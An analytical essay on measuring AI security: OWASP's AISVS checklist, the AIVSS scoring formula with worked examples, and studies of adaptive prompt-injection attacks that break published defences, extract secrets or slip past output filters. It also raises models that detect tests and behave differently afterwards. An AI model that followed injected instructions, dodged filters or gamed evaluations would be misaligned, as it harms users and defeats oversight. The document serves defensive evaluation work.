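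Whether an assessor would have caught this depends on how they checked. OWASP accepts testing, inspection or audit. An assessor inspecting Cortex would have seen an approval step, but might have found the gap by spending a day trying to get past it. Beard similarly recommends combining AISVS with penetration testing and warns against treating AISVS as an annual checklist.

The same problem is easier to quantify with filters. The AISVS draft required a filter or classifier to screen all outside input for prompt injection. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* asks what share of attacks the filter has to catch and how many harmless messages it may block. The draft specified neither, so a filter meets the requirement whether it stops 50% or 99% of malicious emails. If the law firm receives 5,000 outside emails a day, a filter that blocks 2% of harmless ones will hold up about 100 daily,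 and the staff may soon ask someone to turn it off.

Some requirements are even further from what a buyer cares about. A draft requirement from HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies companies' security, centres on a regular, documented evaluation of whether a system needs measures to make it robust. A company could carry out the evaluation, conclude that the system needed no such measures, and pass.

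A control can be easy to audit even when it is known not to work. CoSAI complained about the gap between vague advice such as "establish AI governance" and technical advice such as "implement gradient masking". Gradient masking hides the information an attacker would use to find small changes to an input that will fool a model. An assessor could confirm in an afternoon that a product uses it, but in 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke most of a group of published defences that relied on it.

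Checking behaviour is also less certain than checking a setting such as the credential schedule, which gives the same result each time. CoSAI noted that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, depending on its settings, chance and the conversation so far. Suppose a requirement said that the assistant must not follow instructions in outside emails, and the assistant follows 7% of them. An assessor who tried one email would pass the assistant 93% of the time, and one who tried ten would still pass it about 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48).

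For some absolute requirements, testing can show that a system fails but never that it passes. For example, requirement 11.8.2 in the AISVS draft was that a security review step "cannot be overridden or bypassed through prompt injection". One successful attack would disprove this, however many attacks had failed before it.

### Adding numbers to the list

OWASP could add pass marks, for example by requiring that no more than 1% of attacks succeed. Each such requirement would then be an attack test with a threshold, and would need everything that makes an attack success rate meaningful, including a threat model and the judge's error rates. A single threshold would also be wrong for many products, because the harm from each successful attack depends on what the product is allowed to do. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* asks OWASP for a method that companies could use to work out what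 is good enough for each control, rather than for fixed thresholds.

The AISVS draft had the beginnings of a measurement standard. Under requirement 11.1.3, a developer measures how often a model produces harmful content and flags any rise beyond "a defined threshold", which the developer sets. Under 11.6.2, a company tunes its detector on both clean and malicious examples and documents the rate of false alarms. Two companies can pass with very different numbers, but a buyer can ask for those numbers. A law firm that asked for the threshold, test conditions and result for each requirement would learn much more than it would from a ticked checklist.

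A model that can detect when it is being tested could make those numbers unreliable, because it might refuse malicious instructions during an assessment and follow them afterwards. The AISVS draft addressed this only at Level 3. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* calls that backwards, arguing that the whole standard depends on trusting test results. The criticism is fair for requirements that depend on the model's behaviour, but many don't. A mail server that refuses to send anything the user hasn't approved will do so whether or not the model has detected a test. Lists work best for controls like this, which are outside the model and which an assessor can check without trusting it.

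Many companies also can't check much of the list themselves, because they rent their model from a supplier. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* estimates that such a company controls "maybe 10%" of AISVS. This guess looks low, because the same post lists five of the draft's 14 chapters as ones these companies can act on, including those on input validation, agents and human oversight. For the rest, the post advises them to ask the supplier for evidence and to reconsider the purchase if it refuses. CoSAI's shared responsibility framework can help a company and its supplier agree on who is responsible for what. But if the supplier says only that it has tested the model against known attacks, the assistant's maker can pass that statement on to the law firm without either of them knowing how many of the attacks succeeded.

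## The view that each weakness should get a severity score

An attack test or a requirements check usually leaves a developer with a list of problems. The maker of the email assistant might learn that a stranger's email can make the assistant forward contracts, that the assistant's logs skip some actions, and that one of its code libraries has a known flaw. If the company has only two engineers, it has to decide what to fix first. Supporters of severity scores would give each weakness a number so that the company can fix the most severe ones first.

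In ordinary software security these lists are very long. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published 40,009 flaws in 2024, over 38% more than the year before, according to *From Description to Score* (2025). If each flaw has a score, a company can set a rule, such as fixing anything above 9.0 within a week, and have software sort the flaws. The company only needs to know which of two problems is worse, not how secure the whole assistant is.

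### CVSS and the complaint about agents

Most companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams. Version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023, according to the NVD. An assessor rates a flaw on eleven metrics to get its base score. Five describe how hard the attack is, for instance whether the attacker needs an account or a user's help. The other six describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the system with the flaw and in other systems the flaw can affect. The score runs from 0 to 10, with Medium starting at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0. A company can then adjust the score for current threats and for its own environment. If it doesn't, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* uses the worst case for both.

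Critics say that CVSS scores leave out how an AI agent is deployed. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a score of 8.0. It calls the flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a different risk score for AI, also lists the lack of AI-specific modifiers as a drawback of CVSS.

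The complaint applies more to the base score than to CVSS as a whole. The base score is meant to describe the worst case on any system, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends adding the threat and environmental metrics to get a score for a particular deployment. FIRST introduced separate names for the combinations to reinforce that CVSS is "not just the Base score" (The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023)). CVSS also covers part of OWASP's example, because its metrics for other affected systems include harm that spreads beyond the database. But it has no metric for whether an agent acts without approval or still has a malicious instruction in memory a week later.

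### How AIVSS works

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds those questions to CVSS. It is separate from AISVS, OWASP's similarly named list of requirements. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP doesn't seem to have released a later version, and the security vendor Spektion still listed 0.8 as current in mid-2026.

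An assessor starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score, rates the agent on ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1, and adds up the ratings. Two formulas give the result:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first term, 10 − CVSS, is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10, and the factors determine how much of that gap the uplift closes. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 (the default) if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default close to 1 because many attacks on agents are plain sentences that anyone can copy, and because AI can turn a description of a weakness into a working attack. The mitigation factor is 1.0 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

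Suppose two assessors score the weakness that lets a stranger's email make the assistant forward a contract. Both give it a CVSS score of 6.0, but they rate three of the factors differently.

| Factor | Scores 0 if the agent... | Scores 1 if the agent... | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | needs a person's approval for every action | acts alone in live systems | 1 | 1 |
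| Tools | can only read, or has no tools | has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language | takes only structured inputs | plans and acts on plain-language prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Context | ignores its surroundings | bases decisions on broad signals | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | always does the same with the same input | varies a lot, with weak guardrails | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | leaves a full record of its decisions | leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1 | 0.5 |
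| Persistence | has no memory | remembers things between sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | uses one fixed account | can take on other roles as it runs | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | works alone | works in a complex group of agents | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | can't change its own set-up | can change its tools or write and run code | 0 | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | | **7.0** | **5.5** |

The company has a filter that stops some malicious emails, so both assessors choose partial mitigation. Someone has demonstrated the attack, so both use 0.97. The first assessor gets

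uplift = (10 − 6.0) × 0.70 × 0.97 = 2.716

score = (6.0 + 2.716) × 0.83 ≈ 7.2

which is High. The second gets an uplift of 2.134 and a score of 6.8, which is Medium.

Both sets of ratings are defensible. The first assessor thinks years of old mail count as broad context, while the second thinks a mailbox is a narrow source. The first notes that the logs don't explain the assistant's choices, while the second gives some credit for having logs at all. OWASP tells users to act on a difference such as 6.8 against 7.2, which it considers meaningful because the scores fall in different bands. Here the whole difference comes from three half-point judgements about the same weakness.

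Even so, assessors may not disagree often. In a test reported in *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), eight raters matched a reference band in 111 of 120 ratings, though they used an older AIVSS formula.

Getting the CVSS score may take some work. OWASP rules out scores from the previous version, 3.1, because its metrics differ from those in 4.0. But *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) still used 3.1, on the grounds that research and vulnerability databases had not fully adopted 4.0. A team that has only a 3.1 score for the flaw in its code library would have to rate the flaw again under 4.0 before it could use AIVSS.

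### What the uplift does to a list

The current formula fixes a serious fault in version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the factor sum. As a result, an agent could score lower than ordinary software with the same flaw. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5 to score threats to Google's protocol for payments by AI agents, including a replay attack, in which someone reuses a signed payment authorisation. The attack's CVSS score was 8.9, but its factor sum of 4.0 lowered the AIVSS score to 6.3, or Medium. The same inputs in version 0.8 give 9.3, or Critical. OWASP has also replaced one of the ten factors, so a fresh assessment might differ slightly from 9.3. Comparing AIVSS scores therefore requires checking which version produced them.

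In version 0.8 the uplift can't be negative, but it is largest for the mildest flaws. That is odd for a system that OWASP bases on the idea of agents as a "force multiplier", because a real multiplier would add most to the worst flaw. However, OWASP couldn't simply multiply on a scale that stops at 10. Three of its ten worked examples have a factor sum of 6.5. Of these, a compromised code library with a CVSS score of 9.3 gains 0.4 points, missing logs with a score of 5.3 gain 3.0, and a manipulated assistant with a score of 2.1 gains 5.0. The assistant ends up at 7.1, or High, even though it has no relevant tools and only gives some inaccurate answers.

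OWASP replies that a large uplift on a small CVSS score is useful because it shows that the agent's set-up is the main source of risk. The company should therefore limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. This is good advice for the email assistant, because someone will always find another way to phrase a malicious email. But the advice comes from the breakdown of the factors, and a team that sees only "7.1" won't know which factors to change.

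The uplift also narrows the spread of scores. With a factor sum of 7.5 and the default multiplier, it closes about 73% of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. Even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 7.3 if nothing mitigates it, so every unmitigated weakness in such an agent is High or Critical. CVSS alone rates three of OWASP's ten examples Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. OWASP also says to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so a company with these ten weaknesses would have seven tied for first place. But OWASP chose its examples from the most serious risks and assumed no mitigation, so the scores on a real list would probably be more spread out.

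It is also unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the weakness. In the scoring table, they describe the agent. If every weakness in the email assistant gets the same ten ratings, AIVSS will rank them in the same order as CVSS, unless they differ in mitigation or in how far attackers have got in exploiting them. AIVSS would then help a company compare weaknesses in different agents, but not decide which weakness in a single agent to fix first.

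OWASP's examples suggest the other reading, since they score a factor 0 when it plays no part in the attack. For the missing logs, OWASP rated language and context at 0 because the fault was in the code, which gave a score of 8.3 (High). An assessor who rated the agents themselves, and found that they took plain-language instructions and used broad context, would get 9.2 (Critical). Aviv and colleagues avoided some of this confusion by writing their own rules, such as counting non-determinism only when a decision by the language model helped the attack succeed.

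OWASP's scoring method may count some features twice. When assessors rate the harm to other systems in CVSS, OWASP tells them to include everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and through other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then raise the score again for much the same reason.

All ten factors have equal weight, so half a point for poor logs counts as much as half a point for acting without approval. OWASP lists which factors matter most for each kind of risk, but the formula doesn't use that list.

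### The mitigation factor

The choice of mitigation level affects the score far more than any one of the ten factors. If the first assessor judged the assistant's safeguards to be strong, the score would drop from 7.2 to 5.8. To get the same drop through the factors, the assessor would have to lower factor ratings by half a point about nine times.

Strong mitigation also limits every score to 6.7, because 10 × 0.67 is 6.7. A weakness would still be Medium even if it had the maximum CVSS score, was in an agent with the maximum factor sum, and was under active attack. If the company had a rule to fix every High weakness before release, the rule would not apply to this one. With partial mitigation the limit is 8.3, so nothing can be Critical.

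One argument for the limit is that OWASP reserves the strong rating for safeguards that people have validated, that work consistently in real conditions and that, where possible, block the action if they fail. A mail server that sends nothing without the user's approval might qualify. If it stops the contracts from leaving, the company can reasonably fix something else first. But the low score then depends on the approval step staying on. If an update turned it off, the weakness could go from 6.7 to 10, and the company would find out only if someone scored it again.

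OWASP is more concerned that people will trust safeguards too much. It justifies the floor of 0.67 by saying that no mitigation can remove all the risk an agent adds, because testing can't fully anticipate how agents behave. This is a good reason to keep the factor above zero, but it doesn't show why the floor should be 0.67 rather than 0.5 or 0.8. OWASP calls the value provisional, says the designers agreed on it, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

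The factor also reduces the whole score, including the CVSS part. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, yet the first assessor's result with strong mitigation is 5.8, below the weakness's starting score of 6.0.

A company could also count one safeguard twice. Requiring approval for every message lowers the autonomy rating from 1 to 0, and an assessor might also treat it as strong mitigation. Lowering the autonomy rating alone reduces the first assessor's score from 7.2 to 6.9, and counting the mitigation as well reduces it to 5.6. The scoring rules don't specify which score is right. They also don't specify how many attacks a safeguard has to stop to count as effective, so the score depends on a test of resistance that AIVSS leaves to the assessor.

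### Adding up ranks

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal: they show which weakness is more severe, but not by how much. For this reason, OWASP says that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 is not the same as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, and tells users never to average scores.

The warning against averaging scores when the distances between them are unknown is sensible, but it applies equally to adding the ratings that go into each score. An agent that remembers things only within a session gets 0.5 for persistence, and one with long-term memory gets 1. Nobody has shown that the first is half as risky, or that this half-point difference equals the one between partial and missing logs. AIVSS adds these ratings anyway, then multiplies the total by the points left on another scale.

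OWASP defends the scores by saying that users should rely on the severity bands and ignore the decimals, which come from the calculation and don't reflect real precision. This works for scores such as 9.4 and 9.7, which fall in the same band, but not for scores near a boundary, where a tenth of a point can decide the band.

OWASP is also working on a companion method that uses decision trees, based on an existing approach called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An assessor using a decision tree answers a series of questions and arrives at an action instead of a number. For the email assistant, the questions might be whether anyone is exploiting the weakness and then whether the assistant can send mail without approval, with "fix today" as the result if both answers are yes. Two assessors could still disagree about an answer, but they would know which question they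 disagreed on, and neither would have to decide how many points to assign to memory. OWASP intends people to use the trees together with AIVSS to turn its severity bands into decisions for a particular organisation, so any mistakes in the bands would carry over into those decisions.

OWASP compared its approach with expert opinion in December 2025 by asking contributors to rank the ten core risks by severity. They put access control violations first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. In the worked examples, goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten. Both results can be right, because the contributors ranked whole categories and the example is one mild case. For the same reason, the survey can't confirm the formula. The contributors had also helped to write AIVSS.

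### From one weakness to a whole product

A law firm can't compare two assistants by combining their severity scores. OWASP forbids averaging, and a total would count against the vendor that looked hardest for problems. A vendor that had never tested its assistant would have no known weaknesses to score. The firm could compare the worst known weakness in each product, but that would also favor a vendor that had tested less.

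OWASP nevertheless suggests that a company committee use AIVSS scores, along with its own judgement, to classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk before release. It gives no rule for turning a list of weaknesses into one class. The classification can help a company decide how much testing an agent needs, but two companies might classify the same agent differently.

The scores are more useful to an outsider who can see how the assessor reached them. OWASP's guidance makes recording the inputs optional, but its template for machine-readable reports requires the CVSS details, all ten ratings and both multipliers. A buyer with a report in that format could change a rating it disagreed with and recalculate the score.

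### How OWASP ranked the 2026 Top 10

A company also has to decide which kinds of weakness to look for. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks them, and the 2026 edition was the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. Practitioners' votes reportedly counted for 75% of the ranking and a set of 6,639 incidents for 25%. The OWASP GenAI Security Project confirmed in its September announcement that it had tested expert opinion against "thousands of real-world incidents", but gave neither the weights nor the exact number of incidents.

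If the reported split is right, votes can easily outweigh recorded incidents. Suppose each risk had a vote score and an incident score, both out of 10. A risk with 10 for votes and 0 for incidents would get 7.5 overall, ranking above one with 6 for votes and 10 for incidents, which would get 7.0.

Giving votes more weight is defensible, because incident records are incomplete. Companies don't notice every attack, they may log a hijacked assistant as a malfunction, and a new kind of attack has no history. But practitioners may vote for whatever has been in the news. The ranking is most convincing where the votes and the incident records agree. Michael Bargury, one of the leaders of AIVSS and co-founder of the security company Zenity, said they agree most clearly on "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power to act than it needs. It is now third on the list.

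For the maker of the email assistant, that is a reason to check early whether the assistant really needs permission to write to strangers.

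## Whether test results hold against an attacker who adapts

The tester who measured 7% on the email assistant used 200 emails, but a thief isn't limited to those. If one email fails, the thief can look at how the assistant replied, change the wording and try again. A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response.

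Standards need results that people can compare, which favours static tests. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, gives every defence the same task and the same attack, because a comparison means little if one defence faced a stronger attack. It leaves out adaptive attackers. But if a vendor's 2% attack success rate rises to 90% once someone has studied the filter, a certificate for the 2% is of little use to a law firm with a determined enemy. AIVSS severity scores have the same problem, because their rating for safeguards depends on somebody's test of them.

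### Twelve published defences

The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

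Nasr and colleagues had three kinds of automated attack and one human kind, and for each defence they chose the one they thought most likely to work. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes an attempt, sends it, scores the response and uses the score to write the next one. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest. The researchers used each defence's original test set-up and added some benchmarks of their own. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, so scoring errors by the automated judge don't explain the results.

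| Defence | How it works | Test | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | AgentDojo | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | AgentDojo | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned against known jailbreaks | HarmBench | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | HarmBench | 100% |
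| StruQ | Trains the model on injected instructions | Making the model print a set phrase | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model on injected instructions | AgentDojo | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Attacker sees the detector's verdict and confidence | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | As above | 71% |
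| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a secret test task | Switching the model to another task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Attacker without, then with, knowledge of the defence | 76%, then 95% |

A few of the defences have static test results to compare with the adaptive ones. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate. A buyer who relied on those numbers would have expected almost complete protection.

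The percentages can't be used to rank the twelve defences because the set-ups differed, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't make it the best. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested only whether each defence would break. Of two defences at 95%, one might have taken an attacker ten minutes to break and the other a month. All twelve depend on getting a model to recognise or ignore an attack, and none works by taking away an agent's permissions.

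### How much of the gap comes from adapting

A fair estimate of the gap between static and adaptive attacks needs the same cases in both tests. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used different cases in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested seven defences on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and took the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defence. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%, but the difference in cases may account for some of this apparent doubling.

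But the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive figure from only 40. He and his colleagues picked those 40 because a simpler attack had already worked on them against the undefended model. They say that running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have taken too many resources. This selection could account for much of the difference between the two figures. A rate of 21.7% on 420 cases is about 91 successes. If only 210 of the cases were vulnerable, and all the successes were among them, the static rate on vulnerable cases would be 43% without any adaptation.

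The gap was also smaller on a second model, at 11.5 percentage points, so the average across the two models is 15.8. The evidence is better for particular defences. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had low static rates but adaptive rates of up to 50%, and selection alone would have to multiply a low rate many times over to produce such an increase.

He and colleagues then trained a defence that checks each action against the user's request. It kept the success rates of all six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models. This is stronger evidence than there was for most of the twelve broken defences, because the attacks were adaptive. But the designers were again testing their own work, on 40 cases per model. Even if no attack had succeeded in 40 cases, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%.

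*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It tests agents that browse websites for a user, with an attacker who controls a pop-up that looks harmless but leads somewhere malicious. The researchers built 180 fixed attack pages for each of two kinds of agent, one that works only from screenshots and one that also gets a list of the page's buttons and links. They ran every page against every defence. An automated attacker, given information on how the defence worked, then made up to ten attempts to improve each page, and the researchers tested the best version in three new runs. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as typing into a fake login form, before the defence raised an alarm.

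Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent. But attacks using fixed pages had already succeeded 78% of the time on average against the ten defences for screenshot agents, and 81% against the eleven for the other kind. Most of the defences had no measurable effect even before the attacker adapted. Adaptation raised success rates sharply where a defence had been working. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in screenshots, held attacks using fixed pages to a 15.9% success rate on one kind of agent, but adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time.

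Several of the same defences had cut attack success to nearly zero on an older set of attack pages, whose pop-ups stated the malicious request openly. So a new static test exposed most of the weakness, and adaptation exposed most of the rest. This matters for anyone writing a standard, because old test cases can overstate how well a defence works, and writing new ones takes much less effort than building an adaptive attacker.

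Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell to 0%, but the detector then raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. The figures from before retraining match those for the fixed pages, so the retrained detector doesn't seem to have been tested against an attacker who adapted to it, though a vendor could still truthfully report the 0%.

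### A filter that never leaked

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested defences against an attacker that adapts over repeated attempts. They put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's instructions and had a second model try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round and learned from each round. Both models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The team compared nine configurations, from no defence to every defence at once, using more than 20,000 attacks.

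After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked good. With security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions, only 0.4% of attacks had leaked anything. Deep and colleagues then continued testing each defence until it suffered a critical leak, such as all three secrets in one reply, or reached 500 rounds. Screening the user's input failed at round 39, written rules such as never revealing credentials failed at round 49, and marking the user's text as data lasted until round 84. Telling the model which instructions had priority lasted 247 rounds, and putting rules at both ends lasted 277. Each defence seems to have been tested in a single campaign, so the difference between 247 and 277 may be luck.

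Only the output filter leaked nothing, both alone and combined with all the other defenses. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues ran each of these two configurations three more times and reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks. At the 5,000 attacks per run they give, that is the total for each configuration, or 30,000 for both.

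The score of zero is less impressive than the number of attacks makes it seem, because the scoring program looked for the secrets the same way the filter did, by matching text. A reply that gave away a secret in a reworded or encoded form would have passed the filter, and the scorer would have recorded no leak. Because the filter and the scorer shared this blind spot, which Deep and colleagues acknowledge, a score of zero was close to guaranteed.

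All the other defences combined also gave some protection without the filter. In that run, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where one complete secret scores 0.30, so no secret leaked in full there either. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

Their advice to enforce security in code outside the model is still sound, because persuasion doesn't work on a text-matching rule. But an attacker can still exploit gaps in what the rule covers. For example, if the email assistant's mail server blocks messages that contain the text of a contract, a thief can ask for a summary instead. Blocking every address the firm hasn't approved would stop the summary too.

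### What Vassilev proved

Apostol Vassilev claims that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Taken at face value, this claim would settle much of this argument in advance. The proof is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026.

Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker, *C*. Given a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*, the checker returns 1 if *p* proves *T*. The main theorem is that every checker has a blind spot, a true statement *T* for which

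C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

The first version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. It also requires infinitely many unacceptable prompts, which exist because anyone can keep lengthening a bad prompt by putting harmless sentences in front of it. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. *T* is the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".

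1. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. With infinitely many unacceptable prompts, *T* must be true of some of them.
2. Now take a program that searches through all those prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of *T* for some *x*, and then outputs that *x*.
3. The number *n* appears in this program once and takes about log₂ *n* bits to write, or 20 bits when *n* is a million. So for large *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
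4. If the program ever finished, it would be a short program that outputs *x*, although it had just found a proof that no such program exists. It therefore never finishes, and the checker never accepts a proof of *T*.

This shows that a checker can't prove certain facts about how far a prompt can be compressed. Those facts are separate from whether a prompt is harmful or whether the model will obey it. Vassilev moves from one to the other in a single sentence, concluding that there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy. But a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The *x* in the proof even comes from the set of prompts that the policy, by definition, "deems unacceptable and blocks". The assumptions also allow a guardrail that blocks every prompt, which would be useless but would let no attack through.

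A second version of the theorem covers real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. It uses the same statement about program length, so it has the same gap. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, a complete list of the bad ones exists in principle. Vassilev answers that nobody has the resources to go through them all, which is true but doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

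The paper's informal argument is more convincing. Guardrails mostly judge what a text means, people can express the same intent in endless ways, and a finite set of rules will miss some of them. The record of the twelve defences fits this argument well. The argument is a good reason to expect any filter that interprets language to fail eventually. It doesn't extend to every safeguard, although Vassilev said in NIST's announcement that some prompt could potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system. A prompt can't make the email assistant send mail, for instance, if the assistant has no way to send it.

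The practical conclusion holds with or without the theorem. Vassilev notes that the proof shows these prompts exist but not how to find them, so defenders can keep making the search harder. Vassilev wants red teams to look for new attacks before criminals do, developers to update the guardrails continuously, and companies to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can spend.

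### What a measure of attacker cost would look like

The simplest version is a curve, *S(b)*, showing the share of goals an attacker achieves with a budget of at most *b* attempts at each. A tester would report *S* at several budgets, or the budget at which *S* reaches an agreed level such as one half. *AutoPI* (2026) introduces an automated attacker for prompt injection and reports its success rates as a function of budget.

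*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, so it reached a 50% success rate somewhere between ten and a hundred attempts. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon did better on a different test, reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026). It was the most robust of the models tested, resisting 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. The attacker never reached a 50% success rate, so a tester would have to report the effort required as "more than the full budget".

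Attempts are only a stand-in for money. A stranger who sends a lawyer a hundred odd emails will probably get noticed. But if the assistant is on sale, the thief can buy a subscription, rehearse on it for a month and send the lawyer one email. What matters is then the price of the rehearsal, and the thief can spread it over many victims:

cost per victim = cost of finding the attack / number of victims + cost of delivering it

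If finding an attack costs $10,000 and it works on a thousand law firms, the search costs $10 per firm. A search that looks too expensive for robbing one firm may therefore be worthwhile for someone robbing many. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of reuse is easy. Attack pages tuned against one model succeeded, on average, between 84% and 95% of the time against agents running on two other models with the same defences. FAR.AI's leaderboard, which prices jailbreaks in dollars, is a start, but a standard would also need to include the number of targets each attack works on.

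A tester also measures only what their own attack cost. A more skilled attacker may find a cheaper one, so the measured cost is an upper limit on the true cost and will fall as attackers' tools improve. In the *Agent Swarms* experiments, models were less resistant to stronger attackers.

Comparing two products therefore requires testing both against the same attacker. Deep and colleagues tested three undefended models, each attacked by a copy of itself. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. Because each model faced a different attacker, Claude's result may mean that it is good at keeping secrets or that it is bad at extracting them.

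The number of tries an attacker gets varies between tests even more than the type of attacker does. Zhang and colleagues allowed ten tries per page. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence meant to identify what caused each of an agent's actions, allowed 200 per case and gave the attacker a description of the defence. Deep and colleagues allowed up to 5,000. Until testers agree on a few standard limits, readers can't tell whether a defence with a lower attack success rate is stronger or just faced an easier test.

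### The case for testing anyway

People who favour attack tests can accept nearly all of this and still ask for better tests. One proposal is to standardise the attacker instead of the attacks. *CoER* (2026) trained an attacking model, froze it and used it against every defence. The model still reacts to each defence, so the test is adaptive, but every product faces the same attacker. This answers the objection in *AgentSecBench* about unequal attacks. However, vendors could train against the frozen attacker, just as they could against 200 published emails. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat automated attacks as a target. Whoever ran the standard would need to replace the attacker regularly and keep the current one private.

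In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues, of the security company LaunchSafe, set out a protocol for testing defences that work outside the model. These defences use fixed rules to decide which actions an agent may take, whatever the model has read. Some have excellent results, but mostly on static benchmarks. Progent, for example, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in its designers' tests. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the twelve broken defences also had excellent results on static benchmarks before they were broken.

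Under the protocol, the attacker knows the rules and optimises against them. The attacker also tries to mislead the system about where text came from, trick users into approving actions and find indirect leaks. The tester reports the attack success rate, how much useful work the agent still does, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much the defence slows it down. Counting approvals is useful because users who are asked about every email will soon click "yes" without reading. The protocol doesn't set a budget for the attacker, which is a serious omission if defenders hope to make attacks require more resources.

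Narisetty and colleagues then tried the protocol on Progent, using a small open model as the agent. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence, 4.2% with Progent, and 2.6% with Progent against an attack written specially to beat it. They call this one small data point. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the standard attack, so a real adaptive attacker should succeed at least 4.2% of the time. The 2.6% result therefore means that the special attack was weak. It was a single handwritten template, with none of the optimisation that the protocol calls for. One of the three simulated workplaces had no successful attacks even without a defence, so it couldn't show any benefit. With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about fifteen times as many calls to the model. LaunchSafe builds its own products on this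 approach.

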